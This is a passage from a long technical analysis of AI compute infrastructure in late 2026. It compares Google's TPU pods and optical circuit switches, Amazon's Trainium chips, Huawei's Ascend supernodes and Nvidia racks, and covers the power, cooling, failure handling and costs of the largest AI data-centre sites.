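The fibres from the cubes lead to optical circuit switches. Inside each switch, tiny mirrors tilt to send the light from one fibre into another. Unlike an ordinary switch, an optical circuit switch doesn't turn the light into an electrical signal or read the address on each packet, so it adds almost no delay and packets never queue in it.

However, the mirrors take milliseconds to move. In one millisecond, an Ironwood link can carry 100 MB, so the switches can't choose a new path for every message. Google's software sets the mirrors when a job starts and normally keeps them in place until the job ends.

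The rows of a torus close into rings, so matching links on opposite faces of a cube must connect to the same switch, and each cube therefore connects to 48 switches. Google can make any two cubes neighbours by moving the mirrors in the switches, wherever the cubes' racks are.

Most jobs use part of the pod, called a slice. Before Google had these switches, a job that needed 128 chips had to wait for 128 idle chips in one block. Now the scheduler can take any two free cubes. It can also choose the slice's shape. 32 cubes can form a block of 8 × 16 × 16 chips or a long bar of 4 × 4 × 128. The block has eight times as many links across its middle as the bar.

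The switches also let Google replace a failed cube. A slice of 2,048 chips depends on 512 host CPUs. If each host works 99.9% of the time and hosts fail independently, all 512 work at once only 60% of the time. But a pod has 144 cubes, enough for four such slices and 16 spares. At the same failure rate, only about two of the 144 would have a broken host at any moment. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, when a chip or host fails, the software points the mirrors at a spare cube, reloads the last saved copy of the model and continues.

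One failed chip takes 63 working ones out of the job, and the spare cubes make up 11% of the pod. Huawei's UB-Mesh design sets aside a far smaller share, with one spare chip for every 64. Jouppi and colleagues reply that spares and the switches to connect them could fill nearly half of each rack, and that Google couldn't adjust a fixed number of spares per rack after learning how often parts actually fail.

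Google trained its Gemini 2.5 model on several of the 8,960-chip pods in more than one data centre. Jouppi and colleagues report a goodput of 93%, meaning the run lost 7% of its potential progress to failures and recovery.

### Traffic that suits a torus

Much of the traffic in training can travel around rings, and a torus consists of rings. In an all-reduce, each chip cuts its table of numbers into as many pieces as there are chips in the ring. It passes one piece to the next chip, adds the piece it receives to its own copy and passes the sum on. After one trip around the ring, each chip has the finished total for one piece, and a second trip gives every chip the rest.

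Each chip sends data only to its neighbours, and all links carry the same load. Each chip sends at most twice the size of the table, however long the ring is. A longer ring takes more steps, which matters little for the large messages of training but a lot for the small ones of decode.

Engineers arrange their models to fit the torus. According to Google Cloud, its three dimensions give them three axes for parallelism. In JAX, Google's programming library, an engineer describes the chips as a grid and decides which kind of parallelism uses which axis. In an 8 × 16 × 16 slice, tensor parallelism could use the axis of eight and data parallelism the other two. Google's compiler, XLA, then determines which transfers the chips need. Data parallelism can also extend between pods over the slower data-centre network, as it did for Gemini 2.5.

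Each TPU also has four SparseCores, which can carry out an all-reduce or all-gather while the main cores keep computing. Google originally designed them for recommendation systems, and they take up about 5% of the silicon. The 910C, by comparison, needs half of its vector cores to get full speed from its network.

### Traffic that doesn't

Large mixture-of-experts models also need all-to-all exchanges, which are slow on a torus because much of the data has to pass through other chips on the way. The Ironwood pod has a bisection bandwidth of 76.8 TB/s, about the same as CloudMatrix 384, but has 24 times as many chips. Each chip's share is 17 GB/s, or 3% of what it can send.

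Smaller slices give each chip much more all-to-all bandwidth. In one cube with its rows closed into rings, each chip can send about 200 GB/s in an all-to-all. By DeepSeek's rule of 6.1 TFLOPS per GB/s, that is enough to hide V4-Pro's expert traffic behind 1.2 PFLOPS of computing. This is 53% of Ironwood's peak in BF16, more than most training runs reach, but only 26% of its peak in FP8. In a slice of 8 × 8 × 8 chips, both limits halve. An engineer training such a model would therefore want to keep all 384 of a layer's experts in one cube, six to a chip, and use the rest of the pod for other kinds of parallelism. These limits assume an even load and no other traffic, so real ones would be lower.

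Ironwood is inexpensive for serving despite its torus network. SemiAnalysis estimates that when each user receives 100 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on the B300. But the comparison uses FP8, which leaves the Nvidia chips' FP4 circuits idle, and the costs depend on rental prices as well as speed.

### The eighth generation

In April 2026 Google announced two successors, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for serving. It added the 8tx and the 8i Max in November. In mid-November Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four as "coming soon", so Ironwood was the newest generation customers could rent. The figures below for the 8t and 8i come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

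| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152, of which up to 1,024 active |
| Network | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Peak per chip | 4.6 PFLOPS (FP8) | 12.6 PFLOPS (FP4) | 10.1 PFLOPS (FP4) |
| HBM per chip | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth per chip | 7.3 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Fast memory on the chip | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |

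Google advertises 121 EFLOPS for an 8t pod, nearly three times the 42.5 EFLOPS of an Ironwood pod, but the 8t figure is for FP4 and the Ironwood figure is for FP8. Gupta and Mugazambi write that FP4 doubles the speed of the matrix units, so in FP8 the new pod would be only about 1.4 times as fast. The 8t also has less memory bandwidth than Ironwood.

The links improved more, reaching 19.2 terabits per second per chip according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. That works out to 1.2 TB/s in each direction, twice Ironwood's figure. A new scale-out network called Virgo connects 134,000 chips, or about 14 pods, at 50 GB/s per chip. Google says its software can spread one training job over more than a million chips, though Gupta and Mugazambi give no example of such a run.

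For the 8i, Google replaced the torus with a layout called Boardfly. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, data may need 16 steps to reach the farthest chip. Boardfly puts four chips on a board and connects eight boards directly to one another with copper to form a group. Optical circuit switches then connect every group to all the others, so no chip is more than seven steps from any other. Google claims up to 50% lower latency for communication-heavy work. The 8i also has a separate unit that adds up partial results near the network ports, and Google sized its on-chip memory for the key-value caches of reasoning models, according to the company's *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

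The 8i pod, which Google designed for mixture-of-experts models and fast answers, has about an eighth as many chips as an 8t pod. That makes it close in size to the Atlas 950 that Huawei now sells.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out its own accelerator, Trainium. The current generation, Trainium3, came out in December 2025. Each chip has 144 GB of HBM and peaks at about 2.5 PFLOPS in FP8, a little over half of Ironwood's speed. Up to 144 chips share a fast switched network in what Amazon calls an UltraServer. Together they peak at about 360 PFLOPS, the same as Nvidia's GB200 rack. Amazon's own network adapters connect UltraServers into larger clusters. The analysts Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) recall in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that they once nicknamed Trainium3 "the Amazon Basics TPU", after the retailer's range of cheap own-brand goods.

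In December 2026 Amazon announced Trainium3SR, a version of Trainium3 for faster inference. It pairs a Trainium3 with a new chip built around SRAM, according to Amazon's *亚马逊发布更快的AI推理芯片Trainium3SR，并公布Trainium、Graviton和Nitro系列新进展*. SRAM, the memory on the processor chip itself, holds far less than HBM but is much faster to read, which helps in decode. Amazon designed an open-weight model, Ergo, together with the hardware, and says the model can generate 2,200 tokens per second. If that is the speed for one user, each token takes less than half a millisecond.

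Trainium4 should follow in the second half of 2027. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports that it will have ten times Trainium3's compute, five times its memory bandwidth, and twice its memory capacity and link bandwidth. The tenfold figure probably refers to FP4, as Amazon's earlier sixfold target did. Up to 1,152 chips will share the fast network, eight times as many as now. Amazon also used AI agents to help design the chip. They ran hundreds of power-saving experiments in under a week instead of months, and made one important circuit 30% more efficient.

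### Which models run on them

Google trains and serves its own Gemini models on TPUs. Vahdat (2026) writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google also sells TPU capacity to nearly 100 customers, including other frontier labs, and has begun placing the chips in customers' data centres. To help sell the chips, Google has promised to cover up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it doesn't own, according to Dina (2026) in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*.

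Anthropic is the largest known outside user of both chips. It trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and calls Amazon its main cloud provider and training partner. It has since signed up for far more capacity than the million TPUs in its 2025 deal. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists up to 5 GW from Amazon and 5 GW of new TPU capacity from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. InterCapital puts the Google and Broadcom deal at about 3.5 GW, for delivery between 2027 and 2031.

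Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it must pay Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It pays only as the clouds deliver the capacity. All three also rent out Nvidia GPUs, so these sums don't show how much will go to TPUs and Trainium. Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, were $900.9 billion in November, with $70.7 billion due within a year (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

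Amazon uses Nvidia GPUs as well as Trainium. Its cloud chief, Matt Garman, said AWS would install 2 million more of the GPUs over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

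## The sites that hold hundreds of thousands of chips

The largest AI sites contain thousands of supernodes. The computing equipment at Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Memphis, Tennessee, could draw about 1,246 MW in late October 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

This measure, IT power, is the most that the chips and their surrounding servers and switches can use. Cooling and other equipment add 20% to 50%, while actual consumption is usually 60% to 80% of capacity. Many of the estimates rely on satellite images. Nearly all the power that chips use turns into heat, so researchers can count the cooling units outside a building and estimate how much equipment they could cool. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80% of such estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 could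 therefore easily have as little as 900 MW or as much as 1,700 MW.

### How a site fits together

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, each has 103 MW of IT power, and the first has about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs. That many GPUs fill about 700 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which draw 120 kW each, or about 83 MW in total. The other 20 MW can supply the scale-out network, storage and ordinary servers, with some margin.

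A Clos network with three layers of 64-port switches connects at most 65,536 chips, which is enough for one building. A non-blocking network for all of Abilene's roughly 400,000 GPUs would need a fourth layer or switches with more ports. Operators can avoid much of the expense of such a network by providing less bandwidth between buildings and using the links between them for data parallelism, which needs little bandwidth.

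Storage has to supply the training text and save the state of the run. Supplying the text is the smaller job. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take about 130 TB at four bytes each, and the chips read them over several weeks. A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the training state, can reach 25.6 TB, and engineers save many.

Sites remove heat in different ways. Colossus 2 began with 121 air-cooled chillers, which work like large air conditioners and could support about 200 MW. SpaceX later added rows of dry coolers, in which fans blow outside air over pipes. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, cools its servers directly with outside air, so it needs no separate cooling plant. Huawei's buildings in Inner Mongolia use cooling towers that evaporate water.

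Electricity reaches a site at high voltage, and transformers in a substation step it down. Abilene already had a 200 MW substation, enough for two buildings, and the developers added a 1 GW substation for the rest.

Companies can also split a training run between cities. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro were trained in 60 days, each step would take about 15 seconds. Two sites, each with a copy of the model, would have to send each other 3.2 TB of corrections per step, at two bytes per parameter. That requires 1.7 terabits per second in each direction, which five ordinary 400-gigabit links could carry. The real requirement is higher, because most of the corrections become available only late in the step. Distance adds little delay, since light crosses 2,000 km of fibre in 10 milliseconds.

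Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centres. China has a research network that connects 40 cities. Its operators claim 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. That figure means little unless we know the workload, because it would be easy to reach with data parallelism and very hard with tensor parallelism.

### The largest sites in December 2026

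The table compares the three largest sites by IT power with one of Huawei's largest. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100, so one Nvidia B200 or B300 GPU counts as about 2.5 and one Huawei 910C as 0.76. The figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except for the chip counts at the three American sites and the cost of Colossus 2, which are extrapolated from Epoch AI's earlier figures to the sites' current size.

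| | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle | Abilene | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | SpaceX, Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Huawei's cloud customers |
| Chips | about 580,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s | over 1 million Amazon Trainium2s | about 400,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s | about 113,000 Ascend 910Cs and 910Bs |
| IT power | 1,246 MW | 1,037 MW | 824 MW | 170 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 1,475,000 | 818,000 | 1,019,000 | 81,000 |
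| Cost | about $47 billion | $39.3 billion | $31.2 billion | $6.4 billion |
| From land clearing to first operation | 8 months | 16 months | 16 months | 20 months |

The costs are about $38 million per MW at every site, even Huawei's. They were probably calculated from the power estimates, so they can't show which site was cheaper to build.

SpaceX acquired Colossus 2 when it bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. Workers had begun clearing land at the site a year earlier, beside an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates each stage from satellite images and SpaceX's stock-market filing. About 110,000 GPUs were running by October 2025, and another 110,000 by April 2026. By mid-June, at least 220,000 more were running.

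SpaceX says in the filing that it brought the first cluster online in 91 days, and that a 100 MW site normally takes two years. It must have started counting the 91 days well after the land clearing.

On 6 December Musk wrote that Colossus 2 would about double in size within about 30 days (Winer, 2026, *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*). SpaceX would have to add as much capacity in a month as it had in the previous 20 months. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 1,776 MW in the first quarter of 2027. By Winer's count, Colossus 2 already exceeds the 1,074 MW that all publicly known AI sites in the European Union combined should have by the end of 2026.

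Gas turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, provide much of the power. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, agreed in August to supply two of the buildings with more than 100 MW. The whole site can draw about 1,680 MW, including cooling.

New Carlisle has 18 buildings in operation. By October 2025 the first seven contained nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The site has more IT power than Abilene but less computing power, because Trainium2 delivers less computing per watt than Nvidia's newer chips. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) puts the cost at $11 billion, which probably excludes the chips. The local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, supplies the campus from the grid. Fourteen more buildings should raise the site's IT power to 1,925 MW in 2028.

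At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses. An Oracle executive said in September that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November, but Oracle had given no date for them. The site uses on-site gas and grid power, some of it from local wind farms, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but moved that capacity to other sites, and Microsoft took over the neighbouring land.

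Meta's Prometheus in Ohio comes next with 676 MW, followed by Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta with 636 MW. Prometheus is behind the forecast of more than 1,360 MW by late 2026 that GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported in January. The forecast may have included cooling, but adding 40% for cooling would bring the site to only about 950 MW.

Despite such delays, the IT power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its computing power has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt.

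### When something fails every few minutes

In most training runs, every chip must finish its part of a step before any chip can start the next, so a single failure stops the whole job. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. It traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

The job was interrupted every 3.1 hours because it used so many GPUs. Each GPU caused an interruption only about once in five and a half years. At the same rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour. A job using all of Colossus 2 would stop every five minutes, though a job of that size is unlikely and several customers share the site.

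More links per chip also mean more failures. Suppose one optical transceiver in 200 fails each year. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 14 transceivers each, as in CloudMatrix 384, would have 19 failures a day. Google's cubes each have 1.5 outgoing optical links per chip. With that many transceivers per chip, the cluster would have two failures a day.

After a failure, the software reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Saving more often leaves less work to repeat but interrupts training more. A standard approximation for the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × time to save × time between failures). If saving takes one minute and failures come every 3.1 hours, as in Meta's run, the best interval is 19 minutes and the job loses about 10% of its time. With a failure every five minutes, it would lose more than half.

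Saving can be much faster than that. If 4,700 H100s split a 25.6 TB checkpoint evenly, each saves only 5.4 GB. At 50 GB/s, a chip can copy this to its server's main memory in about a tenth of a second and then resume training. The server sends the data to storage in the background, along with a copy to another server in case the first one fails. If the whole pause lasts one second, a job with a failure every five minutes loses only about 8% of its time to saving and repeated work.

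Restarting can take longer than saving. If each restart took 10 minutes, the maximum Huawei promises for its cloud service, a run like Meta's would lose about 5% of its time. With restarts that long, a job that failed every five minutes would never resume.

The largest runs therefore have to continue while engineers repair the broken part. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes doing this with data parallelism, in which each group of TPUs has its own copy of the model, so the other groups can keep training when one fails. Each failure delays training by tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more, and training runs at about 97% of full speed until the missing group returns. Spare parts, such as whole cubes in Google's pods or single chips in Huawei's UB-Mesh design, shorten the repair.

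### What delays a site

The hardware for a 1 GW site costs tens of billions of dollars and loses value even if the finished site has no electricity. If the hardware costs $38 billion per GW and lasts five years, that loss is about $630 million a month.

Power stations cost much less than the sites they supply. Lockwood's *AI datacenters* describes three gas plants that will provide 2.3 GW for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana by 2028 and cost $3.2 billion. That is $1.4 billion per GW, about 4% of the cost of the site itself. The problem is how long it takes to get power, because a utility may have to build new transmission lines and substations before it can connect a large site, and buyers of large transformers often wait two years or more.

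Many companies therefore generate their own power. The largest sites proposed in the first half of 2026 would run entirely off the grid, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). Patel (2026) reports in *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* that Google is building a site in the Texas Panhandle alongside more than 1 GW of wind, solar, battery and gas power.

On-site generators still need permits. Environmental and civil rights groups sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that it was running the Southaven turbines without permits. The groups believed there were 33 turbines, but the state regulator later confirmed 46, and the research firm Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP, a civil rights group, asked for an emergency order to shut down the turbines, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

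Texas stopped approving permits for data-centre gas plants for two months in 2026 and resumed in November. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the state approved about 5 GW within a week of resuming. One permit allows 620 gas engines totalling 2,582 MW at Stargate Frontier, a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, near Abilene. An earlier permit for 709 MW covered less than half of what the campus needs. More delays are possible because governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has said she would pause all data-centre permits until the state has new rules.

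In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. By August, 54% told the Pew Research Center that data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. In New York, the Tonawanda Seneca and the Sierra Club are fighting a planned 500 MW site in court, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*.

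### Huawei's planned SuperCluster

In September 2025, Eric Xu announced the Atlas 950 supernode, which has 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which joins 64 of these supernodes. The SuperCluster would have 524,288 chips and peak at 524 EFLOPS in FP8 and about 1,000 EFLOPS in FP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*.

Each supernode has 128 compute cabinets, so the cluster would have 8,192 of them, plus 2,048 cabinets for communications equipment. At 100 kW each, the compute cabinets alone would draw about 820 MW, as much as all the IT equipment at Abilene. The cluster's FP8 computing power would equal that of about 265,000 H100s, roughly a quarter of Abilene's and less than a fifth of Colossus 2's.

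Its network would also need frequent repairs. Liao and colleagues estimated that a UB-Mesh supernode of 8,192 chips would have a network failure every 98.5 hours. At that rate, 64 supernodes would have one about every hour and a half, not counting failures of the chips themselves, the links between supernodes or the extra optical fibre in the version of the Atlas 950 on sale.

There is no public evidence that anyone is building a SuperCluster. Huawei hasn't delivered the 8,192-chip supernode that a SuperCluster depends on, and a customer would need 512 of the 1,024-chip machines to match a SuperCluster's chip count.

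DeepSeek's planned cluster in Inner Mongolia comes closest to a SuperCluster, with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, or 31% of the SuperCluster's chips. At 64 chips per 100 kW cabinet, they would draw about 250 MW. 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) relays a press report that the whole site will be gigawatt-scale and that DeepSeek doesn't currently plan to train models on these chips. Shortages of memory and other parts limit this year's output of the 950DT to a few hundred thousand, and DeepSeek's order alone could take more than a year to fill.

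### Plenty of electricity, too few chips

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Inner Mongolia also offers data-centre companies cheap land and a cool climate, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). In August the energy company Envision opened a campus in the region's city of Ulanqab, with a planned capacity of 2 GW. The company claims the world's largest token output from a single AI data centre.

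However, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 or so largest AI sites that Epoch AI tracked in July were in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) searched China's main data-centre regions and reviewed the leading candidates in depth. They found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. If they are right, Envision's campus is still far from its planned 2 GW.

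At Horinger, Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on four buildings and estimated that the units could cool 286 MW of equipment. Blurred fans in one satellite image and water vapour in another suggested that some buildings were running. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, after allowing for empty racks and leaving out one building that had not opened yet. The 910Cs would fill 273 CloudMatrix 384 supernodes, which would draw 153 MW. That fits the estimate of 170 MW for the whole site. The estimate of computing power is less certain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

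Huawei took almost three years to reach 170 MW at Horinger, while SpaceX reached 1,246 MW at Colossus 2 in 20 months. The next building at Horinger will have room for 100,000 Ascend 950s but may not be fully running until February 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

To match Colossus 2's computing power today, Huawei would need 1.9 million 910Cs at one site, more than twice the 907,000 that Cottier and Bye say it had sold by the end of March 2026. Electricity would not be the obstacle, because at Horinger's efficiency the site would need about 3.1 GW, less than 0.3% of what China's power stations generate on average.

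## The designs compared on the same measures

Huawei adds both directions of a link when it quotes bandwidth, Nvidia has counted dies as GPUs, and Google quotes FP4 speeds for one pod and FP8 speeds for another. The table below gives the number of packaged chips, link bandwidth in one direction, and speeds without sparsity.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950, on sale | Atlas 950, announced | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Google Ironwood pod |
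|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the fast network | 384 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 72 | 72 | 9,216 |
| Peak in FP8, PFLOPS | 578 (INT8) | 941 | 8,000 | 360 | 1,260 | 42,500 |
| HBM, TB | 49 | 98 | 1,180 | 13 | 21 | 1,770 |
| HBM bandwidth, PB/s | 1.2 | 4.1 | 33 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 67 |
| Link bandwidth per chip, TB/s | 0.39 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Bisection bandwidth, TB/s | 75 | about 28 | about 230 | 32 | 54 | 77 |
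| Network | two layers of switches, mostly optical | hierarchy, optical between cabinets | hierarchy, optical between cabinets | one layer of switches, copper | one layer of switches, copper | 3D torus with optical circuit switches |
| Power, MW | 0.56 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 0.12 | about 0.18 | about 9 |
| Status, December 2026 | over 1,000 deployed | in commercial use | no known delivery | in use since 2025 | over 1,000 racks shipped a month | in use since 2025 |

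Several entries are estimates. The bisection figures for the Atlas 950 assume that Huawei wired it like the published UB-Mesh design. The Atlas 950's power figures count 100 kW for each compute cabinet and nothing for communications cabinets. The power figures for Vera Rubin and Ironwood come from the power of whole sites, so they include cooling.

Huawei's 1,024-chip machine fills 16 cabinets and has a quarter less FP8 computing power than one Vera Rubin rack, but it has 4.7 times as much HBM and three times the total memory bandwidth. If the wiring follows the published design, its two halves can exchange data about as fast as the two halves of a Blackwell rack, which has one-fourteenth as many chips. Sending some traffic through the large switches could double that rate.

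### Huawei's claim of 6.7 times Nvidia's computing power

In September 2025 Xu compared the planned 8,192-chip Atlas 950 with the Nvidia rack then called NVL144, now the Vera Rubin NVL72. He said Huawei's machine would have 56.8 times as many processors, 6.7 times the computing power, 15 times the memory and 62 times the link bandwidth.

The 6.7 figure is the ratio of the Huawei machine's total FP8 compute, 8 EFLOPS, to the 1.2 EFLOPS that Nvidia had announced for its rack, according to Tom's Hardware. The ratio of totals is correct, but it compares 160 cabinets on 1,000 square metres with a single rack. Seven Nvidia racks would match the Huawei machine's FP8 compute. They would take up only about 44 square metres, even if each needed as much floor space as a Huawei cabinet.

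Xu counts processors by package for Huawei and by die for Nvidia. By package count on both sides, Huawei would use 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power. The memory ratio of 15 understates Huawei's advantage, because it implies about 77 TB for Nvidia's rack, which must include the CPUs' memory. In HBM alone, Huawei's planned machine would have had 57 times as much as Nvidia's rack.

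The next table starts from the Atlas 950 cabinet that Huawei sells, with 58.8 PFLOPS in FP8 at about 100 kW.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 per chip, PFLOPS | 1.5 (INT8) | 0.92 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 4.6 |
| FP8 per cabinet, PFLOPS | 36 (INT8) | 59 | 360 | 1,260 | 295 |
| FP8 per kW, PFLOPS | 1.0 (INT8) | 0.59 | 3.0 | about 7 | about 4.6 |
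| BF16 per kW, PFLOPS | 0.52 | 0.31 | 1.5 | about 1.6 | about 2.3 |
| HBM bandwidth per kW, TB/s | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.8 | about 7.7 | about 7.3 |

Nvidia's new rack has 19 times the FP8 performance of the Atlas 950 per chip, 21 times per cabinet and about 12 times per kilowatt. The last ratio is the least certain, because Nvidia hasn't published the rack's power. If the rack drew 250 kW instead of 180, the ratio would still be 8.6. Huawei's figure of 100 kW may also be higher than the cabinet's normal draw, but the cabinet would have to run on about 20 kW to match even the Blackwell rack per kilowatt.

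Nvidia's lead is larger in FP8 than in BF16 or memory bandwidth. Per kilowatt, Vera Rubin leads by about five times in BF16, which many training runs still use, and by three times in memory bandwidth. The FP4 comparison is similar to the FP8 one. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super* compares 16 EFLOPS of FP4 in Huawei's 160 cabinets with 18 EFLOPS in five Nvidia racks.

Xu also said that the Atlas 950 would stay ahead "on all fronts" of the NVL576, the larger rack Nvidia then planned for 2027. That rack's 144 GPUs, at 100 PFLOPS each, would have peaked at 14.4 EFLOPS in FP4, and Huawei's 160 cabinets would have peaked 11% higher.

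Xu overlooked Google in two further claims. He called the 384-chip supernode the largest in the world, although Google had connected 8,960 TPUs in one pod in 2023. He also expected the Atlas 950 to remain the world's most powerful supernode for several years. Two months later Google opened Ironwood to customers, with more than five times the FP8 computing power that Xu had promised. Data may have to pass through many chips to cross Google's torus, but Huawei's own 8,192-chip design also passes data through intermediate chips. This weakens any argument from Huawei that a torus is not one machine in the same sense.

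### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell GPU. The B300 peaks at 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, 6.75 times the 950DT's 2 PFLOPS. Memory bandwidth is much closer, at 8 TB/s for the B300 and 4 TB/s for the 950DT.

Huawei's 950DT has no official price, so Epoch AI assumed $20,000, half its rough estimate for the B300. At these prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

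The real price is probably much higher. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card in September, after raising the price by 20% to 50% in two months, so even before the increase the card cost about $25,000 to $31,000. The table uses Reuters' prices for all three Huawei chips.

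| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,400 | $11,900 | $37,300 | $40,000 |
| 8-bit TFLOPS per $1,000 | 92 | 84 | 27 | about 124 |
| FP4 TFLOPS per $1,000 | no FP4 circuits | 168 | 54 | 338 |
| Memory bandwidth per $1,000, GB/s | 195 | 134 | 107 | 200 |

At the new price, the B300's lead in FP4 arithmetic per dollar grows from 3.4 to 6.3 times. It also goes from a tie in memory bandwidth per dollar to a lead of 1.9 times.

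Huawei's older and simpler chips are a better buy than the 950DT by these measures. The 910C nearly matches the B300 on bandwidth per dollar, and the 950PR provides half as much FP4 compute per dollar as the B300. A buyer of the 950DT pays extra for faster memory and faster links in a single package.

The 1,024 chips in the largest Atlas 950 on sale would cost about $38 million at the quoted price, compared with about $2.9 million for the 72 B300s in an Nvidia rack. Huawei's chips would therefore cost 13 times as much and provide 2.6 times the FP8 arithmetic and seven times the total memory bandwidth. Cabinets, switches and optical modules cost extra for both systems.

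Electricity for a 950DT costs much less than the card itself, despite the card's poor performance per kilowatt. A 950DT and its share of the cabinet draw 1.56 kW. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run them for five years costs about $4,100, or 11% of the price of the card.

A Chinese company usually can't choose between these chips at these prices, because US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced processors to China. The comparison is therefore more useful for understanding what computing costs in each country than for deciding which chip a Chinese buyer should pick.

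### A lag of three to four years

Epoch AI also measures the gap in years, by looking for the Nvidia chip that Huawei's newest one matches. Huawei's 950DT has half the peak FP8 speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but its memory bandwidth is slightly higher. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei is about four years behind today and will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

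Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation. The Ascend 960 should reach 2 PFLOPS in FP8, about the same as Nvidia's H100. 杨 (2026) reports in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* that Huawei has moved up the first version of the 960 by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. Even on the new schedule, it would arrive more than four years after the H100. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, to be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024.

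The gap in speed can grow even if the lag in years stays the same. Nvidia's per-chip lead in FP4 speed is 6.75 times with the B300, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 17.5 times next year as Rubin replaces Blackwell.

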